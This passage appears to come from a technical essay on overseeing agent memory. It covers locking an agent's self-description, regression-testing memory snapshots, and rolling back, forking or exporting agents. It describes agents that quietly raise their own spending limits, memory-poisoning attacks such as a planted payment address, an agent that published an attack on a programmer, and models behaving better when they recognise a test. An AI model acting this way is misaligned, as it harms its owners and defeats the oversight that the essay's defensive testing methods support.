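+ I understand what Priya wants.
+ I review my lessons every week and drop the ones that fail.
```

Priya can check the prices against invoices and judge for herself whether the agent understands her. But she needs the logs to check whether the weekly review happened, because the agent's ordinary work, such as a few good orders, doesn't show that it did.

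Edits that sound conscientious may be especially easy to approve. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 agents that competed for water and could revise their own values and moral boundaries. Over nine runs, the agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One agent added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its self-description five times without completing a trade. Ng and colleagues warn that such edits don't by themselves show a change in values or conduct, and that the prompt may have encouraged the edits by showing each agent its original and current descriptions side by side.

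An unchanged self-description doesn't prove that behaviour is unchanged either. In a further condition, Tallam let the agent build up memories under the decisive self-description and then restored the cautious one, so a reviewer comparing the self-description with its baseline would have found no difference. The decisiveness score fell only from 7.0 to 5.4, still well above the original 2.0. The score for how well the answers matched the active self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

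This test was small and used a model as the judge. A follow-up on two other models also found that answers stayed different after the restoration, but it couldn't separate the effect of the memories from that of having any extra text in the context. Behavioural tests, the subject of the next section, can at least show a reviewer that an agent's behaviour no longer matches its description of itself.

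Careful readers may also disagree about what an edit adds. Ikeda and Ishikawa had two people judge 100 pairs of Lita's notes about itself and decide whether the second note contained anything new about the agent. The two judges agreed on 58 pairs, and about 57 would be expected by chance. Different instructions might have improved agreement, but the result casts doubt on a review process that relies on one person's impression of whether a self-description has changed.

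### Whether the agent should be able to edit it

OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, can change its self-description. Its *SOUL.md template* describes the file as "yours to evolve" and requires the agent to inform the user of any change, but doesn't require it to wait for approval. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) used a similar file that ended with an instruction not to modify it, which works only if the model obeys.

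Software can enforce the rule instead. Letta's memory blocks are writable by default, but a developer can make them read-only. For memory kept in git, Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem* describes a check before each commit that stops the agent from modifying a file marked read-only or removing the mark.

The main argument for locking an agent's description of itself is that an agent that can rewrite a rule such as "ask before I spend" sets its own limits. Other people and programs may also rely on the description. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system that assigns work to agents partly by name. If an agent's SOUL.md changes over time from describing a code reviewer to describing a general assistant, the agent is still named "code-reviewer", and the system has no way to detect the mismatch.

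A lock also makes it clearer who is responsible for the text. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer's account on The Shamblog, reproduces the agent's SOUL.md, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent's anonymous operator didn't know when those lines had appeared or changed. The programmer thinks that the agent probably acted on its own and that the operator and the agent each wrote part of the file.

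Locking the file against edits by the agent would have ruled it out as an author, and a version history that reliably recorded authorship could have shown who wrote each line. But several lines, including one that calls the agent a programming god, contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them. A lock on the agent's edits doesn't prevent or correct a bad description written by a person.

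One objection to locking an agent's description of itself is that agents are supposed to learn. Letta's *Context Constitution* sets out how agents should use their memory to learn and build an identity, and Letta gives agents tools to rewrite their own system prompts. A locked description also goes out of date. If Priya asks the purchasing agent to book travel as well, its description will leave out travel until someone updates it.

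Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how much a restriction can limit an agent's learning. They told OpenClaw agents to be cautious about changing their identity and memory files, and to wait for the owner's approval. Successful malicious changes fell from 87% to 5% on average across four models, but legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model.

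That result probably overstates the drawbacks of locking a self-description. The restriction covered ordinary memories too, such as a contact's details, which an agent needs to update much more often than its role. An owner who answered the requests could presumably also have approved the legitimate changes.

A more serious objection is that an unlocked entry can still override a locked one, as with other protected entries. Tallam argues that monitoring one part of an agent closely tends to move pressure for change to the parts people monitor less. A lock is therefore useful only if people also review the other entries.

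Several designs lock part of the description. In *L3M*, an agent can edit its own copy of a persona, but only a person can publish changes to the shared original. The agents in *MicroVerse* keep a fixed original profile beside an editable one, so a reviewer has a baseline for comparison. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) keeps a core identity stable and lets a surface layer change freely. However, the surface layer includes the agent's instructions as well as its tone, so a change to that layer could still affect the agent's goals.

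Dividing the file by what each sentence is for makes more sense. OpenClaw already advises users to keep operating rules in a separate file and use SOUL.md for voice, stance and style. Priya could put "Ask Priya before you spend" in a locked instructions file. The agent could propose changes to that file for her to approve, and could still edit notes about its tone itself.

Claims about the agent's record, such as that it asked before placing 38 of its last 40 orders, would come from the logs. Ikeda and Ishikawa similarly recommend that systems report how many entries they have written, merged and kept. But the figure about orders should go to Priya and stay out of the agent's context, because the agent could treat the two orders it placed without asking as a precedent.

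## Testing how a memory snapshot behaves

Tallam's experiment with the restored self-description casts some doubt on premise 4, that the text of memory predicts the agent's behaviour. A behavioural regression test checks behaviour directly. The tester runs a fixed set of tasks with an old and a new snapshot and compares what the agent does.

### How well the text predicts behaviour

Agents often follow their memory, but not reliably. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models web tasks and a short memory recommending a plausible but wrong approach. They compared each run with one that had the same task and starting point but no memory. Depending on the model, agents took the recommended first step in 63 to 72% of cases, so someone who read the memory and expected the agent to follow it would have been wrong about a third of the time.

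The effect of compliance on task success was harder to predict. When Qwen3.5-27B complied, its success rate was 23.5%, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without the memory. For the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, the rates were 21.3% and 23.4%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers chose these 77 tasks because memory affected the outcome for at least one of two Qwen models, so the drops are probably larger than usual.

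Stored prohibitions, such as "Ask before I spend", may be especially unreliable. In case studies from *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, lessons in the prompt made an agent more orderly but didn't reliably enforce critical prohibitions.

The size of a diff is also a poor guide to how it will affect the assistant's behavior. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that remembers conversations and photos. In one case, they edited a record that said a warehouse near an airport cuts delivery times by 20–40%, replacing the figure with "by a significant amount". They then replayed the rest of the conversation and asked a question that the assistant had previously answered correctly. They also made control edits, most of which reversed the order of a record's sentences without changing any fact.

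| Planted error | Did other records or images still hold the fact? | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | No | 71% | 3% |
| Wrong value | Yes | 12% | 2% |
| Missing fact | No | 61% | 2% |
| Missing fact | Yes | 9% | 4% |

An edit that planted an error could add at most three new words, or 12% of the record's length if that was more, while a control edit could reorder every sentence. The controls would therefore often look larger in a diff, but they rarely changed an answer. The planted errors changed most answers when no other record held the fact, but few when another record did. A reviewer can't tell from the diff whether another record holds the fact, because unedited records don't appear in it.

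Jiang and colleagues kept only edits that stopped the altered records from giving the right answer by themselves, so ordinary small edits would do less damage than the ones they tested. They also tested facts rather than rules, and rules may behave differently. For example, an agent with two strict rules and one lenient one might well follow the lenient one.

Duplicate rules can also cause a test to miss drift. Suppose three entries tell the purchasing agent to get a second quote. If the agent loosens two of them, one at a time, its behaviour may not change, because the third entry still requires the quote. When the agent loosens the third, its behaviour changes, and a tester who checks every edit will blame only the last one.

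### Running the test

For the office's purchasing agent, the procedure could be:

1. List the protected behaviours and write a rule for each that a program can check, such as "no order over £500 on a single quote".
2. Write tasks that tempt the agent to break the rules, plus some ordinary ones. In one, a colleague urgently needs a £700 desk and only one supplier has replied.
3. Freeze the model version, tools, prompts and search settings. Replace the real suppliers with simulated ones.
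4. Fork the agent, then load the old snapshot into one copy and the new snapshot into the other.
5. Run every task several times with each snapshot, and restore the snapshot after each run in case the agent has written to its memory.
6. Count violations in the simulated suppliers' order records, and don't rely on the agent's account of what it did.
7. Compare the violation rates for each behaviour.

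The search settings matter because they determine which entries the model sees. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) upgraded the embedding model their system used to search its memory. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5%, although no stored text had changed. A tester who also edited the memory during such an upgrade could mistakenly credit the edit with the improvement.

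Repetition matters because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass or fail without a change to the code. A third snapshot, containing the old memory with its sentences reordered, shows how much of the variation is noise. It serves the same purpose as the neutral memories in the tool-drift benchmark.

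Some behaviours, such as whether a summary leaves out overspending, need a judge. *Designer-RSI* (2026), which tests updates to a graphic design agent's skills, found that the scores a model gave drifted between runs. It therefore gives the old and new versions the same starting materials and has the model compare their results side by side, in both orders.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs with the old snapshot, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 5%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the usual approximation for the number of runs per snapshot is

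$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0671}{0.0009} \approx 585.$$

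That could be 39 tasks run 15 times each with both snapshots, or 1,170 runs in all. Testing only for a rise takes about 461 runs per snapshot. With 20 runs per snapshot, the expected numbers of violations would be 0.4 and 1, which are too close to distinguish.

The cost of testing depends on the agent. In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing, 100 short runs cost about 29 cents on average, so 1,170 runs would cost under $4. But Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on an expensive model at $5 to $15, so the same test would cost between $5,850 and $17,550.

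It also takes many clean runs to show that violations are rare. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of roughly $3/n$, so 300 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that handles 50 orders a week would break the rule about twice a month. The limit applies only to tasks like those tested, so 300 runs of one task reveal little about others.

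Testing several behaviours increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction for this and also allows the verdict "inconclusive". Under this method, an agent that passes 90% of its runs has not shown that it meets an 85% requirement after 50 or 100 runs, but has after 200.

### Getting the same answer from fewer runs

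One way to save runs is to pair them. The tester gives both snapshots the same task, starting state and random seed (where the model allows one), and counts the pairs with different outcomes. If only the new snapshot breaks the rule in a share $b$ of the pairs, and only the old one does in a share $c$, the number of pairs needed is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

If the outcomes in a pair are unrelated, this again gives 585 pairs. If most of the old snapshot's violations recur with the new one, so that $b = 3.5\%$ and $c = 0.5\%$, about 340 pairs are enough.

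The tester can instead stop once the evidence is clear, using Abraham Wald's sequential test, which keeps a running score. To distinguish a violation rate of 5% from a known rate of 2%, each violation adds $\ln(0.05/0.02) \approx 0.916$ and each clean run adds $\ln(0.95/0.98) \approx -0.031$. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the snapshot fails if the score reaches 2.77 and passes if it falls to −1.56. It would pass if the first 51 runs were clean, or fail if there were four violations in the first 32. On average the test takes about 110 runs if the rate is still 2% and somewhat more if it has risen to 5%, while a fixed-length test would take about 190. These run counts assume that earlier runs have already established the old rate.

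In Bhardwaj's comparison on real models, the sequential test needed an average of 22 runs instead of 100 to clear a working agent. Every agent passed every run, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test catches agents that fail.

Testing only the tasks affected by the changed entries may save the most runs. Suppose the new spending rule matters in only one task in five, and in those tasks violations rise from 2% to 17%. Across all tasks the rate rises to 5%, which takes 585 runs per snapshot to detect. Running only the affected tasks takes about 56 by the same formula, though an exact calculation would give a slightly higher number. An edit about quotes could also change how the agent handles something else, such as refunds, so a smaller test of the other tasks is still worthwhile.

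### Separating a model upgrade from a memory change

The office might move its agent to a newer model in the same week that a consolidation rewrites the memory. If violations then rise from 2% to 5%, comparing before and after can't show which change was responsible. A two-by-two design runs all four combinations, as in this invented result:

| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 2% |
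| New model | 2% | 5% |

In this case neither change does harm alone. Perhaps a reworded rule is ambiguous, and only the new model interprets it more loosely. A tester who had tried the new memory only on the old model would have approved it. If the rate were 5% on both models with the new memory, the memory would be the cause. If it were 5% on the new model with either memory, the upgrade would be the cause.

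Detecting such a combined effect takes more runs, because the estimate includes the noise from all four groups. For the three-point effect in the table, the tester would need about 930 runs per combination, or about 3,700 in total.

Goyal and Ray used this design with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answered 160 questions per history from both sets of notes.

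| | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the notes (a difference of 10 to 13 points) than on which model read them (less than four). Replacing Llama with Qwen and having Qwen rewrite the notes would raise accuracy from 37.6% to 47.2%, almost entirely because the notes were better. Switching to Qwen but keeping the old notes would lower accuracy slightly, even though Qwen did far better than Llama when both read the full history. The questions were about facts, so the study doesn't show how changing the model affects how well an agent keeps to its limits.

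A quick check after an upgrade is useful only for finding large problems. Goyal and Ray used accuracy on 20 questions to predict accuracy on the other 140, and their predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average. They recommend using a quick check to stop obviously bad upgrades, but running the full test before approving any upgrade.

### Finding the entry responsible

A failed test shows that the new snapshot is worse, but not which entry made it worse. *DriftGuard* gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address, and removing it is the only change that prevents the theft. Another looks suspicious but is harmless.

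To find the cause, the researchers return to the moment before an action and run the agent twice, once with the original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove any harmful instruction. They record whether the rewrite changes the next action, stops an attack, prevents a rule violation or makes a failed task succeed. They repeat each comparison three times, take the majority result, and use these results to train the model that scores each memory's risk.

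In tests with three different agents, the trained model caught 61 to 67% of the harmful memories planted in the MINJA benchmark, 65 to 73% in AgentPoison and 48 to 55% in MPBench, while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. It did better than general-purpose models that received the same information. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, for instance, it caught 55% on MPBench, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5.

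This is still a weak result for a reviewer. About 4% of the memories in that last case were harmful. Out of 1,000 memories, the detector would catch 23 of the 41 harmful ones and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five would be right.

The check did much better as an automatic defence. In the most severe of three attacks on one benchmark, it cut the attacker's success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task. Wrong flags do less harm here because the system rewrites a flagged memory and tries to keep its useful content.

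In one of the paper's side experiments, which is relevant to premise 4, the researchers retrained the detector without the record of what the agent had done so far in the task. Its detection score on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.11. The record therefore helped in judging a memory's effect, even when the memory's text and the task were available. A person reviewing a diff usually has only the text.

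*DriftGuard* is less suited to slow drift than its name suggests. Its detection benchmarks contain memories planted by attackers, not a long series of small edits. It also changes one memory at a time, so it can miss problems that involve several entries. If any one of three loosened rules is enough to make the agent skip a quote, neutralising them one at a time changes nothing, and all three look harmless. A tester can get around this by reverting edits in groups, for example half of them and then half of the remainder, and rerunning the tasks each time.

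### What current tools have measured

Most tools for testing agents check whether an agent still completes its tasks, but not whether it still stays within its limits. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models in customer support, online shopping and programming. Besides passes and failures, his tool records a "fingerprint" of each run, which includes details such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. He reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But he hadn't deliberately introduced any regressions, so it isn't clear how many of these detections were false alarms.

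Tasks that an agent reliably solves without memory make good tests, because failures with memory are then easier to attribute. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) includes 76 programming tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory. Agents with five different memory systems then failed some of these tasks. The researchers read the records of the failed runs and found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agents tended to treat a memory as the solution without checking that it fitted the current task.

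Several systems already use such tests to accept or reject changes automatically. *SkillOpt* (2026) runs the same 20 tasks under two consecutive versions of an agent's skills and sorts the results into improvements, regressions and unchanged tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) also compares the current version with the proposed one, and allows a loss of up to two percentage points on some measures. Because these comparisons are incremental, small losses can add up unnoticed, as with an incremental diff. Testers should therefore also run the approved baseline snapshot, which increases the number of runs by half.

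*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) guards against gradual losses by rerunning all its test cases as an agent's rules accumulate. It rejects the rules if any earlier case gets worse by a set margin, even if others improve. This is sensible for a purchasing agent, since faster orders don't make up for a skipped approval. But the paper measures task performance, and notes that passing the test doesn't establish that the agent's values are sound.

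### Objections to relying on a test

A test covers only the behaviours that its author thought of. *ReplayLens* (2026), for example, describes five pairs of procedures for writing memories. The two procedures in each pair led to the same decisions on the standard checks, but to different decisions when the researchers rearranged the stored records. Priya might test spending limits thoroughly but never think to check whether the agent has started leaving bad news out of its summaries.

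If she takes tasks from the agent's recent work, the test depends less on her imagination. She can also try the new memory on a small share of real orders before adopting it fully. *BetaMem* (2026), a memory system for robots and similar agents, requires both a replay of old cases and a limited trial before it accepts new rules for managing memory. She can check the test itself by planting a known bad edit, such as £800 in place of £500. If the test still passes, the tasks are too easy or too few.

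Retrieval may also never return the changed entry. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, a basic search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. If a loosened rule reaches the model in 5% of runs, then 300 runs without a violation include only about 15 in which the model saw the rule. The upper limit on the violation rate when the model sees the rule is then about 18%, rather than the 1% it would be if the model had seen it in all 300. The tester should record which entries the model saw in each run and add runs that force the changed entry into the context to see what effect it can have. Normal runs are still needed to measure how often it has that effect.

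Models may recognise that they are in a test. If the agent becomes more careful whenever a supplier looks simulated, violations may disappear with both snapshots, which would hide a real difference between them. Replaying past orders with realistic replies makes the test harder to recognise. The tester can also compare the old snapshot's violation rate in the test with its rate in real work. If the agent skipped approvals in 2% of real orders but never does so in the test, the absence of violations with the new snapshot is weak evidence that it will follow the rules in real work.

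Finally, a test set goes out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with stored experience stop checking whether a service still works as it did before. Adding the service's version number to a memory helped little, because the agents didn't act on it. A test with a frozen copy of the old service would miss this problem, since the stored experience is still correct there. The purchasing agent could pass every test task and still misuse a supplier's updated order form.

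The tester therefore has to add tasks when the tools or the job change, and run the old snapshot on them too, so that they don't mistake a harder task for a worse memory. Sometimes the rules must change too. If Priya raises the threshold to £800 herself, the agent should fail the old £500 test, and someone should update the test. But if people relax a test whenever the agent fails it, the test will drift along with the memory. Whoever changes a protected rule should be able to point to the owner's instruction.

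## Rolling back, forking and exporting an agent

If a test shows that the purchasing agent has begun placing £700 orders on a single quote, the office will want to restore an earlier version. Premise 5 is that restoring an old version removes the effect of a bad edit. That depends on how much of the agent the office restores and on what the agent did between the edit and the rollback.

### Four operations

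Suppose again that the agent raised its threshold from £500 to £800 on Tuesday, and that Priya notices on Friday. She has four options:

| Operation | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one entry | Line 3 goes back to £500 | Another entry still allows a single quote for urgent orders |
| Restore the whole store | Every line goes back to Monday's text | The agent loses what it learned on Wednesday and Thursday |
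| Fork the agent | A second copy starts from Monday's snapshot | The original carries on with the £800 threshold |
| Export the agent | A file records its memory and settings | The file format leaves something out |

Restoring one entry disrupts the agent least. Google's Memory Bank offers this by letting a developer restore a single memory using the identifier of an old revision. But in Tallam's experiment, restoring the agent's cautious self-description undid only part of the change in its answers while the memories it had built up in the meantime remained.

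Some agent software also has an undo function that doesn't restore long-term memory. According to Su and colleagues, the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit returns one session to an earlier request but doesn't restore data kept for the user or for the whole application. Priya could rewind the conversation in which the agent saved £800 and still find that figure in its memory.

There is little research on rolling back, forking or exporting agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and only 27 of them offer any way to roll back.

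### Asking for an old version in plain language

ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. A user can ask for an earlier snapshot in ordinary words, such as "go back to when you needed two quotes above £500".

To make this possible, the software stores a short description of each change beside the snapshot. It then searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar embeddings, and combines the two rankings. If a version $v$ ranks $r_1(v)$ in the first search and $r_2(v)$ in the second, its score is

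$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{60 + r_1(v)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2(v)}.$$

A version ranked second in both searches scores 0.0323, beating a version ranked first in one and fifth in the other, which scores 0.0318. Another model then reorders the best candidates, and the system restores the top one.

Su and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of long interaction histories. The agent took in a whole history, was asked to return to an earlier point, and then had to answer questions as if nothing after that point had happened. The requests contained no version numbers or dates, and the researchers threw out any that didn't identify a single moment.

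On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the system chose exactly the right version 20.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% without the reordering step. The right version was among the top five candidates 38.9% of the time, and the chosen version was within two steps of it 31.2% of the time. On the second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the rate of exact choices is 33.4% in the paper's table but 39.4% in its text.

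A search that picks the wrong version four times out of five shouldn't restore anything without a person checking. Drift would probably make the search harder, since the 12 descriptions of a slowly rising limit would all look alike, and embeddings handle numbers badly. ChronoMem can also restore a version by its identifier, without a search, so Priya would do better to label each approved baseline and ask for it by its label.

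Answers after a rollback were better than one might expect from the choice of version. The table shows LoCoMo scores for three small models. Each score measures how much the words in a model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers (100 is a perfect match).

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer as if rolled back | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
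| The same, with the full history in context | 19.3 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| Search for relevant memories, no rollback | 28.9 | 27.1 | 19.4 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 38.5 | 31.3 |

On questions from part of MemoryAgentBench, ChronoMem scored 45 to 55%, compared with 31 to 36% for search alone. It also produced better summaries of the earlier history than the alternatives.

The answers can be right even though the version is usually wrong, probably because a fact stays in memory for many versions, so a neighbouring snapshot often contains it too. A rollback that stops a few versions short would then have little effect on the test score, but it could matter a great deal for a spending limit.

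Su and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores in the first row to the model's exposure to later information. I'm wary of that explanation because models given the same instruction scored far higher when they could see the full history, so those in the first row may have lacked the facts they needed. The second row is a fairer test of whether a model can ignore what it has read, and these models did poorly on it. They are old and small by current standards, and a stronger model might do better.

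Rollback works only if later information reaches the model solely through memory. If Friday's session already has the £800 threshold in its context, restoring the store won't remove it from that context, so Priya should start a new session after a rollback.

### Restoring without deleting

When ChronoMem restores a version, it deletes every later one. Git has a command that works the same way, called reset. The alternative is to save the old text again as a new version:

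```
Mon  v1  threshold £500
Tue  v2  threshold £800
Wed  v3  adds: Hallam Paper closes at 16:00 on Fridays
Fri  v4  same text as v1, note: "restored by Priya"
```

Resetting to v1 would leave only the first line. If someone later asked why the office had bought so much on single quotes that week, they would find no version with an £800 threshold. With the second method, all four lines remain, and Priya can copy Wednesday's note about Hallam Paper back into the store.

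Deletion is riskier still when the software has to guess which version the user means. If Priya asks for Wednesday's memory and the search returns Monday's, the system deletes every later version, including the one she wanted. Su and colleagues list the lack of branching histories as a limitation and name them as future work.

Other designs keep more history. Engram, a memory system that *Always-On Agents* describes, marks outdated facts as invalid but never deletes them, so a reader can look up what the store held at any past date. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint but gives it a record of its previous attempts. This record can keep an agent that is stuck on a task from trying the same thing twice, but it makes less sense for an agent whose limits have drifted, because a note about the £800 threshold might bring back some of the threshold's effect. Priya should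 keep the later versions where investigators can read them and the agent can't.

Some deletion is necessary, for instance when a later version contains a password. Redacting that one version is safer than discarding everything after it.

### Orders the agent has already placed

A rollback can't cancel an order, but the version history shows when the £800 threshold was in force. Priya can therefore search the purchase records for orders between £500 and £800 placed since Tuesday and check which had only one quote.

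Restoring the store can also cause new mistakes. If the agent ordered toner on Wednesday and noted the order, restoring Monday's snapshot removes the note, and the agent may order toner again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this with simulated services. When they restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before an action it had already completed, it repeated the action in all ten trials. It never repeated the action in ten runs without a restore.

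Many online services guard against duplicates by ignoring any request identical to an earlier one. This works for ordinary programs, but a language model tends to compose a slightly different request each time, so the service treats it as new. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports from users of 12 agent frameworks about repeated or leftover actions.

One-off permissions raise the same problem. Suppose Priya approves a single £900 order, the agent places it, and someone then restores the agent's memory to a point after the approval but before the order. The agent now remembers the approval but not the order. In a small test of this kind, a service that kept no list of used approvals accepted the same approval twice, while a service with such a list refused the second use.

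The remedy is to keep the record of actions outside the memory being rolled back. Zheng and colleagues propose a log that software consults after every restore. If the agent requests an action it has already taken, the software returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They hadn't built this when they published, and it relies on a second model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) similarly concludes that carefully timed checkpoints aren't enough and that agents need lasting records of their external effects.

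That paper also identified 1,357 references in agents' saved state whose meaning depends on something outside it. For example, the entry "use the supplier we chose last time" has the same wording after a rollback, but "last time" may now point to a different supplier.

### Contributions made in someone's name

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where agents take part in group discussions on behalf of their users, who can correct them. An agent interviews its user, keeps a free-text memory of their views, and joins discussions on a schedule without asking each time. In each discussion, it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed statements. The site combines the rankings to pick a statement for the group.

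If the agent has misunderstood its user, the user can correct its memory, which changes the agent's later contributions but not the opinions it has already submitted. Users can edit or withdraw those opinions, and the site then recalculates the group's result, but they have to find each one themselves. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent, and users whose agents join more discussions have more to correct.

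Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails asking them to review an action. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct. Low and colleagues suggest storing memory as separate units and recording which contributions each unit influenced, so that a correction to a unit could also be applied to those contributions.

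Habermolt is an easy case in one respect, because everything the agents wrote is still on one website that can change it. A purchasing agent's emails are harder to correct because they are in other people's inboxes.

### Summaries and copies

The agent may also have used the bad entry when writing other memories. A midweek consolidation could have added "the office is relaxed about quotes for mid-sized orders" based on the £800 threshold, and restoring line 3 would not remove or correct that sentence.

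Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested how six existing memory systems handle stored items derived from others, such as a summary of a conversation or a procedure learned from earlier tasks. In records of agents' work, they deleted or corrected an original, or changed the tool it described, and checked what happened to the items derived from it. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to the agent, and over 92% of its later actions used outdated information.

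The paper's own method needs a record of which items each new item came from. When an original changes, the software follows these links and withdraws everything downstream at once. If the records are complete, this design ensures that none of the affected items stays available. The software then tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid, and restores it only if it passes a set of checks. The drawback is lost memory. After corrections, the method restored 45.1% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other. After deletions, it restored 22.4% and 5.1%.

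The method is also fragile. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items escaped, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. A single missing link cuts off everything beyond it. If an item sits at the end of a chain of $k$ links and each link goes missing with probability $p$, the software fails to reach it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $k = 19$ this gives 17.4% for $p = 1\%$ and 62.3% for $p = 5\%$, close to the measured figures. The real records branch, so 19 isn't a literal length, but the comparison shows how small gaps add up.

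Few memory products keep links like these. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes that software invalidating a memory should record why it did so, which later claims and actions relied on the memory, and what steps were taken to recover. Without such records, restoring the whole store is the surer way to repair the store itself, because Monday's snapshot can't contain a summary written on Wednesday.

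Even that doesn't affect copies elsewhere. If the agent had added its new threshold to a repository it shares with a colleague's agent, both agents could read it again the next morning. Premise 5 therefore holds only for the text of a single store, given an intact snapshot and a fresh session. Someone has to track down orders, messages and copies one by one.

### Forking an agent

A fork starts a second agent from a snapshot and leaves the original unchanged. This is useful when Priya isn't sure a rollback is right. She can give both copies the same orders in a test environment and see whether the £800 threshold explains the change she noticed.

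raia-live's *Agent Memory File System* brings git's version of this to agent memory. Changes on a branch stay separate until the owner has looked at the differences and merged them, and the owner can also back up and restore the entire memory.

Each fork that stays in use has its own history to review, so three copies that each make five edits a week produce 15 edits to check. A correction to one copy doesn't reach the others unless someone applies it to them too. Forks may also share permissions. If both copies of the purchasing agent can place orders and both remember that toner is low, the office gets two deliveries, so only one copy should have access to real suppliers.

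### What an Agent File contains

Exporting goes further, because the exported file can be moved off the service that made it. The best-documented format is Agent File (.af). In its launch announcement, *Agent File* (2025), Letta promised that developers could use the format to "re-create the exact same agent on a different server". Letta's current documentation, *AgentFile (.af)*, still uses the phrase "exact same agent".

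| Part of the agent | In the file | Not in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Names of the language model and embedding model, context limit | The models themselves |
| Memory and conversations | Memory blocks, which load into the context, and the complete message history | Archival passages, a separate long-term store |
| Instructions and tools | System prompt, the tools' source code, rules for their use | The outside services that the tools call |
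| Settings | Environment variables | Secrets, which the export replaces with blanks |

The missing archival passages are the most awkward gap, because the announcement counted external memories as part of an agent's state. The public roadmap in Letta's *Agent File (.af)* lists support for them, along with converters to other companies' software.

Letta recommends the Agent File format for checkpoints and testing. Its evaluation software can create a fresh agent from the file for each test case, so one test can't affect the memory used in the next, and the tests can run at the same time. This would handle two steps in the regression test, forking the agent and restoring the snapshot after every run. A developer can also keep the file in git beside the tests.

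The exported file is clumsy for reviewing memory because it includes every message. Comparing two exports taken a week apart would show that week's conversations along with a handful of memory edits.

Agent File's role has become less clear since Letta moved memory into git. All Letta agents now use MemFS, but the description of Agent File lists memory blocks and no commit history. Copying the git repository preserves the memory and its past versions, but a full backup also needs the conversations and configuration, which are stored separately. In June 2026, Agent File still had the advantage of working with servers that developers ran themselves in Docker, where Letta didn't yet offer MemFS.

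### Whether a file can recreate the same agent

Even a file with every passage in it would identify the model only by name. When the AI company retires that model, the agent has to run on a different one. The new model can interpret the same notes differently, as happened in Goyal and Ray's experiment, and it might do the same with limits such as "ask before I spend". An open model is safer because the office can keep its own copy of the parameters.

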